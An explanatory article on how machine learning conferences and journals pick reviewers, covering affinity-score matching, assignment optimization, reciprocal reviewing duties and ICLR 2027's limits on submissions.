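# Who judges a machine learning paper: suggested reviewers, conflicts of interest and the quality of peer review

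## How does a machine learning conference choose who judges a paper?

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's unpublished paper and advise whether to publish it. In most sciences, journals organise this. In machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data, the main organisers are three annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, founded in 1987), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, founded in 2013). Researchers submit complete papers, and acceptance normally counts as final publication. Each conference now receives tens of thousands of papers at a single deadline and draws its reviewers largely from the people who wrote them.

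### Why conferences and not journals

The Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, an August 1999 memo for universities that still counted only journal articles, gave computer scientists' reasons for publishing at conferences. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article, and received four or five evaluations rather than two or three. Authors could also present their work in public. The association acknowledged that conference papers had tight page limits and that authors had little time to polish them. It made the case mainly for experimental work, since theorists still traditionally extended their conference papers for journals.

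The association still holds this view. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) calls peer-reviewed conferences the field's primary venue, on a par with journals or preferred to them. But conferences have mostly lost their advantage in the number of reviews, at least in machine learning. ICML now aims for four reviewers per paper, and ICLR 2027 averaged about three reviews by early November 2026. The field's best-known journal also uses three.

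That journal is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). According to its own history, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT founded it in 2000 so that anyone could read its papers for free. The next year, forty people resigned from the editorial board of the older Machine Learning Journal, and Jordan (2001) published their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. JMLR and a second free journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), both accept papers all year round. The journals and conferences overlap a little. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal papers a place at that year's conference, including 64 from TMLR and 16 from JMLR.

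### How large the conferences are

In 2016 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, received more than 2,400 papers and had 3,000 reviewers. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) already called this scale massive in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, because submissions had grown by nearly 40% in a year. ICLR was much smaller, with 490 submissions for its 2017 edition, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*.

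The table compares 2016 with the latest editions that have full figures. The recent figures come from the NeurIPS and ICLR fact sheets and from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment on reviewing with the organisers of ICML 2026.

| Edition | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Senior area chairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | over 2,400 | 3,000 | – | – | Shah and colleagues |
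| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 21,921 | 1,985 | 240 | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 1,634 | 79 | ICLR |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 | 251 | Kim and colleagues |

Much of this growth is recent. ICML submissions nearly quadrupled in three years, from 6,538 in 2023. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The number of reviewers has grown too, but less evenly. NIPS 2016 had more reviewers than papers, while ICML 2026 had about seven reviewers for every ten papers.

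ICLR 2027 is larger again. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) reported in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that it had 40,458 submissions with public ratings and 125,048 reviews by early November 2026. The number of papers initially submitted was higher, but the evidence for the total is thin. Hiemstra (2026) put the total at 60,000 in a social media post, and shared a screenshot of a post in which Denny Zhou wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all earlier editions combined. Authors withdrew some of these papers, and the organisers rejected others early. Scholars called the process unfair, while the organisers said that an influx of poorly written AI-generated work had made some culling necessary, according to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026).

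### The committee and its website

A conference's committee has four levels. Reviewers read the papers and write the reviews. An area chair oversees a batch of papers, checks that their reviewers are suitable, chases late reviews and leads the discussion. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection in a "meta-review", a short report that weighs what the reviewers wrote. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs and try to keep their standards consistent. The program chairs set policy and make the final decisions. ICML 2026 had four program chairs. On the ICML figures, each area chair had about 14 papers, and each senior area chair had about seven area chairs. The four program chairs can look closely at only a small fraction of the papers they decide on, so in practice the decisions depend heavily on the area chairs.

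Ethics reviewers work outside this chain and comment on papers that a reviewer or area chair has flagged. At NeurIPS, they cannot reject papers.

Nearly all of this work happens on OpenReview, a nonprofit website. Its team has built peer review software since 2013, and ICLR was an early user, according to Code for Science and Society's *Welcome and Congratulations to OpenReview!*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that NeurIPS first ran its entire review there in 2021. In 2025 the site handled over 278,000 submissions to more than 1,300 conferences and workshops, according to *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (Pineau, Precup and colleagues, 2025), an appeal for donations. Its signatories described the organisation as chronically underfunded.

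Every author and reviewer needs an OpenReview profile that lists their employers, publications and close professional ties. Conferences use these profiles to keep people from judging papers by their colleagues and friends, and can reject a submission if an author's profile is out of date. OpenReview also holds the papers, reviews and discussion, and controls who can see each message.

### One paper's way through ICML 2026

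Authors first submitted an abstract, with the full paper due on January 28. From January 27 to February 2, reviewers and area chairs looked through the abstracts and placed bids to indicate which papers they wanted to handle or avoid. Software then proposed reviewers for all papers at once, using the bids and affinity scores, which estimate how well a reviewer's past work fits a submission.

ICML area chairs checked the reviewer assignments between February 8 and 11. The conference asked for four qualified reviewers per paper. Area chairs needed a senior area chair's approval to replace more than two of them, because the overall assignment balances several concerns.

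The reviewers had four weeks, from February 12 to March 12. On ICML's form, they wrote a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and questions whose answers might change their minds. They rated soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The scale had no neutral midpoint, so an undecided reviewer had to choose between 3 (weak reject) and 4 (weak accept). Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where 1 meant an educated guess.

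Some reviews do not arrive on time, so ICML set aside March 13 to 23 for emergency reviewers. Area chairs recruited them until each paper had at least three good reviews. As a last resort, an area chair could write one.

The authors saw the reviews on March 24 and answered them in a reply called the rebuttal. ICML allowed one rebuttal, one follow-up from the reviewer and one more reply from the authors, each up to 5,000 characters. From March 31 to April 12, the reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper privately. Each reviewer also had to write a final justification that took the rebuttal into account.

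The area chair's meta-review was due on April 13. ICML told area chairs to rely on the content of the reviews, not just the average score, and to make their reasoning especially solid if they went against the reviewers' consensus. Area chairs and senior area chairs spent April 14 to 18 going over the recommendations. Authors heard the result on April 30, three months after the deadline. ICML accepted 6,552 submissions, or 26.6%, and the other 18,109 were rejected or withdrawn.

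The other two conferences follow the same order with some differences. NeurIPS does not let authors revise the paper during review. In 2026 it began piloting a meta-review before the rebuttal as well as after it, so that authors know which objections matter most (NeurIPS, *Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026). ICLR lets authors upload revised versions while the discussion is open. Its 2027 round is still running. Reviews came out on November 5, 2026, and decisions are due on December 16.

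### Who can see what

All three conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. A paper that reveals its authors may be desk-rejected, meaning rejected without full review. TMLR is also double-blind. JMLR asks for the corresponding author's name on the title page, so its reviewers can see who wrote the paper.

Reviewers can easily learn who wrote a paper, because authors may post it under their own names on a public preprint server before or during review, where a reviewer could find it in seconds. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to search for it and warns authors that aggressively advertising a paper under review may count as a violation. ICML also forbids such searches but concedes that it cannot enforce the rule.

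In the ICLR 2026 round, reviewing stopped being anonymous for many papers. According to ICLR (2026), a malicious user exploited a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately. The flaw had existed since the start of the rebuttal phase, so the organisers froze the discussion and returned every score to its pre-rebuttal value. They also gave each paper a new area chair, who had to work out from the existing exchange how the discussion would probably have ended.

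The venues differ more in what they show the public. ICLR posts every paper's reviews during the discussion, without the reviewers' names, and any logged-in user may comment under their own name. After the decisions, ICLR adds the authors' names to all submissions, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and leaves them online. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews only for accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors opt in. Outsiders can therefore study how reviewers judged rejected papers at ICLR, but mostly not at the other two.

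### One editor with one paper, or everyone at once

At a journal, a person chooses the reviewers. JMLR's editor-in-chief looks over each submission and may reject it without written review. Otherwise it goes to an action editor who knows the area. The action editor can reject it with a single short review if rejection looks very likely, and otherwise picks three reviewers. The action editor may decide based on two reviews if the case is clear, or commission more if it is not. TMLR also assigns an action editor first and reviewers afterwards, and its discussion with the authors is open-ended.

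An editor in this position deals with one paper at a time and can wait for the right person, but this delays the review. JMLR warns that some papers take a long time, for instance when they arrive during a major conference's review period.

A conference works to a deadline, and it has to assign reviewers to all its papers together because each reviewer it gives to one paper is less available for the rest. ICML 2026 needed four reviewers for each of 24,661 papers, or nearly 99,000 assignments, and it had 17,886 reviewers. That comes to about five and a half papers each, in line with the five or six that ICML told reviewers to expect. The organisers had about two weeks to make all the assignments.

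Suppose ten submissions depend on a technique that only six people know well. At four reviews each, the ten papers need 40 reviews, but if each of the six takes six papers, they can supply only 36. Some of them have probably written one of the ten papers and can't review it, and all of them would have to give up every other paper they could usefully review. An editor with just one of these papers would ask three of the six to review it, but a conference has to decide which papers get the experts and which get someone from a neighbouring field.

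### What authors can do about it

The journals give authors the most direct say in who judges their paper. JMLR asks them to suggest three to five action editors and three to five reviewers, and promises to consider the names but may not use them. TMLR asks only for suitable action editors. None of the three conferences asks authors to suggest reviewers for their own paper.

Under reciprocal reviewing, conferences require authors who submit papers to supply reviewers from among themselves. These reviewers judge other authors' work, so the rule doesn't give anyone a friendly judge, but authors as a group do determine who the judges are.

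At both conferences and journals, authors can also exclude people from handling their paper by declaring conflicts of interest, such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper. To prevent abuse, NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if its authors make a false declaration to influence the assignment.

At ICML 2026, authors could also choose whether to allow their reviewers to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They could require reviewers who would not use such a model at all, or accept reviewers who might use one to understand the paper and polish their own prose. Kim and colleagues report that authors chose the stricter rule for 7,041 main-track papers, 29.4% of the total, which excluded every reviewer working under the looser rule.

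Authors also influence who judges their paper by how they describe it. JMLR asks for a list of keywords. NeurIPS 2026 tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area and groups senior area chairs the same way, so the area a paper is filed under largely determines which part of the committee handles it. NeurIPS authors also label their contribution as general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results, and reviewers apply the criteria differently to each. At ICML and ICLR, reviewers bid on abstracts, often before the full paper is final, so who volunteers to review a paper depends on its abstract. ICLR requires abstracts to be genuine and deletes placeholders.

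## How does software match reviewers to papers?

ICML 2026 had to choose nearly 99,000 reviewer-paper pairs out of about 441 million possible ones to give every submission four reviewers. Matching software first gives every possible pair a similarity score, which estimates how well the reviewer would review the paper. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Computers can do the second step exactly, but the similarity scores are often rough.

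*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that conferences compute the similarity between a reviewer and a paper from up to three inputs: an affinity score based on the reviewer's past papers, the subject areas that authors and reviewers select, and the reviewers' bids.

### Affinity scores

For years the standard tool was the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), which Laurent Charlin and Richard Zemel described in 2013. It compares vocabulary. For each document, it counts how often each word occurs and multiplies that count by a weight, which is larger for words that appear in fewer documents. "The" therefore counts for almost nothing and "submodular" for a lot. Two documents score high if they use the same rare words in similar proportions. ICML was still using TPMS in 2023, according to *A Gold Standard Dataset for the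 Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023).

Software that relies on shared words can match a paper to the wrong reviewer. Stelmakh and colleagues give the example of a paper on the "Theory of Information Dissemination in Social Networks", which looks close to the work of an information theorist who may know nothing about social networks. Such software can also miss a suitable reviewer when two groups study the same thing under different names.

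OpenReview instead uses language models that turn a paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts on related topics get similar embeddings even if they share few words. One widely used model, SPECTER, was trained on citations, on the idea that a paper is usually related to the papers it cites. In 2023 OpenReview also offered a general-purpose model called ELMo and an extension, SPECTER+MFR, that gives each paper several embeddings for its different facets. OpenReview still uses pretrained language models in 2026, according to *Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management* (Ji, Bao and colleagues, 2026).

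Either way, the software typically scores each of the reviewer's past papers, then reduces those scores to a single number by taking the average, the maximum or something in between. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maximum can give too much weight to one unrepresentative paper. For example, a specialist in retrieval-augmented generation (language models that look things up) who once co-authored a paper on graph learning can rank near the top for a submission about graphs. The average can instead make a reviewer with two real specialities look mediocre in both.

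Reviewers can limit such errors by choosing which of their papers the software uses. ICML told its 2026 reviewers to list only relevant papers. The list needn't be long. Stelmakh and colleagues found that the accuracy of TPMS stopped improving at about eight recent papers.

### Bids and subject areas

Bids show what reviewers are keen to read now and what they gave up three years ago, which their past papers do not. No reviewer can look through 24,000 abstracts, so ICML uses the affinity scores to decide which submissions each reviewer sees when bidding. Some 2026 reviewers saw lists of papers far outside their field, probably because they had joined the pool after ICML computed the scores. Bids are therefore not an independent check on the scores, since a reviewer whose expertise the software has missed may never see the paper they should have bid on.

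Some papers also get many bids and others few, partly because of the order in which reviewers see them. Fiez, Shah and Ratliff (2020), in *A SUPER\* Algorithm to Optimize Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, consider the advice that conferences should promote submissions with few bids, so that every paper has some willing reviewers. Reviewers can also bid dishonestly, for instance to be assigned a friend's paper.

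Subject areas are the crudest of the three inputs. Authors and reviewers choose them from the same list, and the software measures how much their choices overlap.

### One number per pair

Conferences have combined the inputs in quite different ways. Write $T$ for the affinity score, $K$ for the overlap in subject areas, $B$ for the number that stands for the bid and $S$ for the resulting similarity. Saveski and colleagues give these formulas:

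- TPDP 2021, a small workshop on privacy: $S = 0.5\,T + 0.5\,B$
- NIPS 2016: $S = (0.5\,T + 0.5\,K)\cdot 2^{B}$
- AAAI 2022, a large general conference on artificial intelligence: $S = (0.75\,T + 0.25\,K)^{1/B}$

Bids strongly affect the score in the AAAI formula. Because $T$ and $K$ lie between 0 and 1, a large $B$ moves the score towards 1 and a small $B$ moves it towards 0. The table shows the effect on two reviewers whose papers and subject areas give scores of 0.5 and 0.25 before the bid.

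| Bid at AAAI 2022 | $B$ | Similarity, starting from 0.5 | Similarity, starting from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not willing | 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| In a pinch | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Willing | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Eager | 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

An eager reviewer who starts from 0.25 overtakes a silent one who starts from 0.7. An unwilling reviewer has something close to a veto.

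Nobody really knew whether this was the right amount of power. Organisers chose the formula and its weights by hand after spot-checking a few of the resulting matches.

### The assignment program

Once every pair has a similarity, the rest is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Let $R$ be the set of reviewers and $P$ the set of papers. $S_{r,p}$ is the similarity between reviewer $r$ and paper $p$. $Z_{r,p}$ is the unknown: 1 if reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$, and 0 if not. Each paper needs $\ell$ reviewers, no reviewer takes more than $k$ papers, and $C$ is the set of pairs that the conference bars because of a conflict of interest. The software then solves

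$$\max_{Z}\ \sum_{r \in R}\sum_{p \in P} S_{r,p}\,Z_{r,p}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{r \in R} Z_{r,p} = \ell \ \text{ for every paper } p, \qquad \sum_{p \in P} Z_{r,p} \le k \ \text{ for every reviewer } r,$$

$$Z_{r,p} = 0 \ \text{ for every pair } (r,p) \text{ in } C, \qquad 0 \le Z_{r,p} \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair}.$$

The first line is the total similarity of the assigned pairs. The constraints below it set the number of reviewers per paper, limit the number of papers per reviewer and rule out the barred pairs. At ICML 2026, $\ell$ was 4 and $k$ was about 6.

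The last constraint allows fractions, such as assigning a reviewer a third of a paper, because problems that allow fractions are generally much easier to solve than problems that require whole numbers. The constraints have a mathematical property (total unimodularity) which guarantees that at least one of the best solutions consists only of zeros and ones. The software can therefore solve the easier problem and still get a usable assignment.

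### The worst-served paper

An assignment with a high total match score can still give individual papers poorly matched reviewers. In a simple example, two papers need one reviewer each, and two reviewers can take only one paper each.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Paper 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

There are two possible assignments. If A reviews paper 1 and B reviews paper 2, the total is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. If they swap, it is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The linear program picks the first, which gives paper 2 to someone who barely knows the subject. Swapping lowers the total by 0.1 but raises the similarity of the worst-served paper from 0.2 to 0.5.

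Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, argue that conferences should prefer the swap. They keep the limits on workload but replace the total with the similarity of the worst-served paper:

$$\max_{Z}\ \min_{p \in P}\ \sum_{r \in R} S_{r,p}\,Z_{r,p}$$

They worry that the usual objective hurts unusual papers most. Paper 2 fits neither reviewer well, as is typical of work that is new or falls between fields. Assigning A to paper 1 scores higher on that objective, even though B could also have handled that paper.

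The new objective is much harder to optimize, because finding the exact solution is NP-hard (no known method is fast on all large cases), even if each paper needs only two reviewers. The PeerReview4All algorithm therefore approximates it. It starts with no permitted pairs and adds them one at a time, from the highest similarity down, until the permitted pairs are enough to give every paper its reviewers. In the example, it adds A with paper 1 (1.0) and then B with paper 1 (0.6), but paper 2 still has no reviewer. It then adds A with paper 2 (0.5). Both papers can now have a reviewer, so the algorithm stops without adding the pair at 0.2.

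When each paper needs several reviewers, the algorithm builds several candidate assignments this way and keeps the one in which the worst-served paper has the highest similarity. It then fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the procedure for the remaining papers, so that one paper with no good match doesn't determine the assignments of the others. The general guarantee is loose. With four reviewers per paper, the worst-served paper gets at least about a quarter of the best achievable similarity, though the algorithm provably does better in some cases.

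The swap lowers paper 1's similarity by 0.4 and raises paper 2's by only 0.3. It is still a good one if anyone at 0.5 or above can judge a paper competently, because both papers now have a competent reviewer. It is a bad one if only a reviewer near 1.0 would catch the error in paper 1's main proof. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh leave this choice to the organisers, who can transform the similarities first, for instance by counting only the reviewers above some threshold, though no transformation helps if the 0.2 was wrong.

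### How well the scores find experts

OpenReview has tested its affinity scores by removing one of a researcher's papers from the records and checking whether the software ranks that researcher among the best reviewers for it. Software that passes this test may still not identify who can judge other people's papers. Stelmakh and colleagues instead collected 477 ratings from 58 computer scientists, who each named about eight papers by other people that they had read in the past year and rated their own expertise in reviewing each one from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect).

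The test takes two papers that one person rated differently and checks whether the software puts them in the same order. Random guessing would be right half the time. On easy pairs, where the person was well qualified for one paper (4 or more) and poorly qualified for the other (2 or less), TPMS was right 80% of the time, ELMo 70% and SPECTER+MFR 88%. On hard pairs, where the person rated both papers at 4 or more, every method was right only 57% to 64% of the time. TPMS, an older method based on counting words, matched SPECTER+MFR overall when given full papers instead of just abstracts.

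The sample was small, and 40% of the participants were at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants were also encouraged to include papers that the software might score wrongly, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The survey only compares how well different papers suit the same reviewer, while a conference also has to compare how well different reviewers suit the same paper.

Liu and colleagues collected newer ratings because topics in AI have shifted a lot since 2023. They emailed researchers about recent papers and received 1,055 usable self-ratings, some of which compare two reviewers of the same paper. Their method, RATE, uses a language model to extract keywords from all of a reviewer's papers and embeds the whole list at once, which avoids the choice between average and maximum. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (Pan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also matches submissions to an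 explicit reviewer profile.

*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by starting from the expertise that a paper requires. A language model writes a short list of the kinds needed and marks one or two as essential. A second model learns to check a reviewer's publications against such lists. Checking every reviewer against every paper this way would take too much computation, so a faster embedding model is trained on the second model's judgments. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly in the *MERIT* tests.

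| Method | 2023 ratings: which paper suits this reviewer? | Newer ratings: which paper suits this reviewer? | Newer ratings: which reviewer suits this paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPMS | 71.9% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| SPECTER2 (successor to SPECTER) | 75.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model | 77.4% | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| RATE | 80.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| MERIT | 81.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% |

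The software has improved, but slowly. The last column matters most for a conference and has the least data, about 150 pairs, so the gap between TPMS and MERIT there is only about 13 pairs. DeepSeek's sharp drop on the newer ratings is probably due largely to ties, since it does about as well as TPMS on a measure that doesn't penalize them. It is also a 2025 model, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

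TaxoReview, a method by Ji and colleagues, uses a language model to sort a conference's submissions into a tree of topics. It describes each paper and each reviewer by how much weight they put on each of the most specific topics. The distance between a paper and a reviewer depends on how much weight must move, and how far along the branches, to make their descriptions match. Moving weight to a neighbouring topic adds little distance, while moving it to another main branch adds a lot. For a paper that uses graph neural networks to recommend products in sequence, an ordinary embedding may give high scores both to a graph specialist, who knows half of the subject, and to a recommendation generalist, who shares the vocabulary but knows neither half in depth. Both score lower when matched by tree distance.

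Ji and colleagues ran two studies in which experts judged matches without knowing which method had produced them. In the first, they simulated assigning reviewers to the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, with three reviewers per paper and at most six papers per reviewer. The experts judged 1,254 paper-reviewer pairs from 298 papers. They rated 73% of TaxoReview's reviewers strongly relevant, compared with 63% for SPECTER2 and 60.5% for TPMS, and nearly one in ten of TaxoReview's reviewers irrelevant. In the second study, TaxoReview searched for extra reviewers among some 240,000 researchers outside the conference. The experts rated 68% of its suggestions strongly relevant, compared with 60% for a search with SPECTER2 embeddings.

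These tests are the most realistic so far because they cover complete assignments rather than isolated reviewer-paper pairs. But the judges were outsiders guessing at other people's expertise, which Liu and colleagues consider less reliable than asking the reviewers themselves. The simulation also left out reviewers' bids on papers.

### Text or bids?

A conference normally sees only the reviews that result from its own matching formula, so it can't tell whether another formula would have done better. Saveski and colleagues addressed this with data from TPDP 2021 and AAAI 2022, which had randomized their assignments to hinder collusion. Some reviewers had therefore received papers that a different formula would have been more likely to give them. The researchers reweighted the actual reviews to imitate that other formula. For example, a review counts double if the other formula would certainly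 have made the pairing and the randomized assignment had a 50% chance of making it. For pairs that the randomized assignment could never have produced, they calculated how good or bad the missing reviews might have been.

The workshop had weighted text and bids equally. Any weight on text up to 0.75 gave much the same result. Between 0.75 and 0.9, reviewers' expertise rose significantly. Above 0.9, the imagined assignments differed too much from the real one to give a clear answer.

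AAAI was far larger, with 8,450 papers, but its results are less clear. The researchers varied the weight of text against subject areas. Relying mostly on subject areas made the matches worse, while raising the weight on text above the 0.75 already in use had no clear effect. When they gave positive bids more influence, expertise seemed to rise slightly. The evidence for favoring text over bids therefore comes mainly from one workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, although the paper's abstract states the benefit of text more generally.

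"Quality" here also means the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, since nobody graded the reviews. Text may predict expertise better than bids do, but Saveski and colleagues point out that reviewers may be more willing to come back if they get the papers they bid for.

### What the area chair can still change

People can overrule the software. At NIPS 2016, it chose five of each paper's six reviewers, according to Stelmakh, Shah and Singh. ICML 2026 asked reviewers to check their assignments and report any problems to the area chair. The area chair could replace two of a paper's four reviewers without approval and recruit emergency reviewers later.

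In practice, area chairs had little opportunity to change assignments. An area chair with 14 papers had 56 assignments to check in four days. A better reviewer for one of those papers probably had a full load already. If the limit was six papers each, the 17,886 reviewers could take fewer than 9,000 more assignments in total. There is little evidence on how often area chairs change assignments. The organisers of the TPDP workshop changed three of 285 assignments by hand, and those of AAAI 2022 changed several.

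If nobody in the reviewer pool knows the subject, the organisers have to recruit from outside. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenReview offers almost no automated help with this, so organisers rely on their own contacts, quick searches and the author lists of related papers. These methods tend to bring in people from the organisers' own communities.

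## Who is in the pool of reviewers, and does their experience matter?

The program chairs of a small conference can invite reviewers whose work they know or whom colleagues recommend. The large machine learning conferences outgrew this method about ten years ago. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that NIPS 2016 found 1,176 of its 3,242 reviewers by asking each submission's authors to name someone willing to review, and that 70% of these recruits were PhD students.

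The shortage has worsened since then. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than in 2025. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate that reviewing them takes 184,000 hours, assuming two hours for a proper review.

Experienced people are the hardest to find. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language technology, received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that its reviewers increased from 8,633 to 10,636 over the same period, and its qualified area chairs from 1,415 to 1,424, so the average area chair's load rose from about seven papers to twelve. In 2025, NeurIPS filled more of its area chair positions with self-nominated people, many of them new to the role. The conference's chairs warned that less experienced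 reviewers and area chairs could make decisions noisier.

### Reviewing as the price of submitting

All the large venues now rely on reciprocal reviewing, but they differ in who owes the work.

| Venue | What each paper owes | What busy authors owe | Who is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | One qualified author who agrees to review | Anyone with four or more papers must review | Primary author of two peer-reviewed papers, with the research experience of a second-year graduate student |
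| ICLR 2027 | One qualified author who registers for at least three reviews | Anyone with three or more papers must write at least six reviews | Author of one paper accepted at a listed venue |
| ACL Rolling Review, from May 2025 | Every qualified author must review if asked | Extra reviews in May 2026 | Author of two papers at its main venues and a third there or at a major AI venue |

NeurIPS also requires each submission to nominate one of its authors, as Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, explain.

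None of these qualifications is demanding. ICML lets reviewers decide what "primary author" means, and its chairs may relax the criteria if they have too few reviewers. It encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor. ACL Rolling Review has somewhat stricter requirements because it worries that outside reviewers would judge papers by another community's standards. But it relaxed them in May 2026, and conceded that this might harm the quality of reviews.

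ICML and ICLR both exempt papers without a qualified author from the reviewing requirement. Area chairs and organisers do not have to review either.

### What large laboratories owe

A laboratory can satisfy a rule requiring one reviewer per paper by nominating the same person for every paper. In *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), ACL Rolling Review described large laboratories that submitted many papers and nominated the same senior author for all of them. ACL Rolling Review spent three rounds asking prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions, but the formulas became complicated, and members of a big laboratory often didn't know about all of its papers. It then copied CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and made every qualified author available to review. Its simulation suggested that this would reduce the average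 reviewing load to about four papers.

Suppose a laboratory submits 12 papers. Its professor is an author of all of them, and nobody else is on more than two. Since 2026, ICML has allowed one person to be the designated reviewer for at most two papers. The laboratory would have to supply six reviewers, if it has that many qualified authors, and they would write 30 to 36 reviews, while its own papers would need 48. At ICLR, the professor could satisfy the rule for all 12 papers by registering for six reviews, although the papers would need about 46 at the 2026 average. At ACL Rolling Review, every qualified member of the laboratory could receive papers to review.

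*Governance Outruns Analysis* (Xing and Brian, 2026) applied ICLR's 2027 rules to the conference's 2026 submissions and divided each paper's reviews equally among its authors. The average paper had 5.7 authors and received 3.8 reviews, so each author accounted for about 0.67 of a review per paper. Someone who has one paper and registers for three reviews does 4.45 times their share. Someone with 20 papers accounts for more than 13 reviews and must write six, or 0.45 times their share. The required number of reviews equals an author's share at about nine papers.

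Few authors have that many papers, so the rule would still require authors with three or more papers, who made up 14% of the total, to write about 24,000 more reviews than their share. Another 81% of authors would not have to write any. The rule would supply 84% of the reviews ICLR needed, and the organisers would have to find volunteers for the rest. Xing and Brian propose requiring each qualified author to write about 0.87 reviews per paper, which would cover the whole demand. An author with 20 papers would then have to write 17 or 18 reviews.

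### Papers that bring no reviewer

The program chairs reported in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers and chairs. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted those it reviewed at about half the rate of papers with an author on the list. Only about 15% of the papers with no author on the list had a single author, and about 40% had an author who had submitted more than one such paper.

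Many of these papers probably did have an author who was qualified to review. Xing and Brian looked up the authors' publications and found that only 8.7% of the 2026 submissions had no author who met the 2027 standard. The true figure may be lower, because their records miss some older publications. The low acceptance rate therefore describes a mixed group and is weaker evidence about newcomers than it seems.

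ICLR's new rules for 2027 allow each author at most one paper that has no qualified author, and at most 20 papers in total. If authors are still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR rejects their excess papers at random.

The chairs argue that a fast-growing field has too few experts to read everything, and that AI systems now let people produce something that looks like a paper without being able to check its claims. They say the one-paper limit still lets newcomers submit, and point out that ICLR accepted many excellent papers from the group without reviewers. The 20-paper limit is meant to stop mass submission and prevent a qualified researcher from lending their name to an unlimited number of newcomers' papers. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they feared that a lower limit would hurt junior researchers, who cannot always control which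 papers their group leader joins. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 in 2026. Xing and Brian count 101 such people, one of whom had 54 papers.

The chairs concede that the limits have drawbacks. An established researcher from another field may have published nothing at the listed venues and so count as a newcomer. A junior researcher may have several good papers waiting after poor reviews elsewhere. The one-paper limit also encourages gift authorship, in which a qualified researcher joins a paper as an author without contributing to it.

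The incentive is strong. A team of newcomers can submit one paper, or up to 20 if a qualified co-author joins them. Let $c$ be the fraction of the credit for a paper that the lead author keeps after adding this person. With $m$ papers ready to submit, the lead author gains if

$$m\,c > 1.$$

Xing and Brian point out that a lead author with 20 papers benefits from adding the co-author if they keep more than 5% of the credit. Few newcomers have 20 papers, but one with three still benefits if they keep more than a third. This calculation treats all papers as equally valuable and leaves out any reluctance to cheat. ICLR says it is watching for such arrangements.

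Arbuzov and colleagues object that submission limits change which papers enter the process but not how reviewers judge them. They simulated ICLR's one-paper rule in a model fitted to experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The rule blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. The simulated conference accepted 89% of the best papers (the top 3%) with the rule, compared with 91% without it. Authors new to the field made up 29% of the pool but led 76% of the blocked papers.

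ICLR's limit of 20 papers affects too few people to save much time. A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of the hours, but it also kept about 6% of the best papers from reaching a reviewer.

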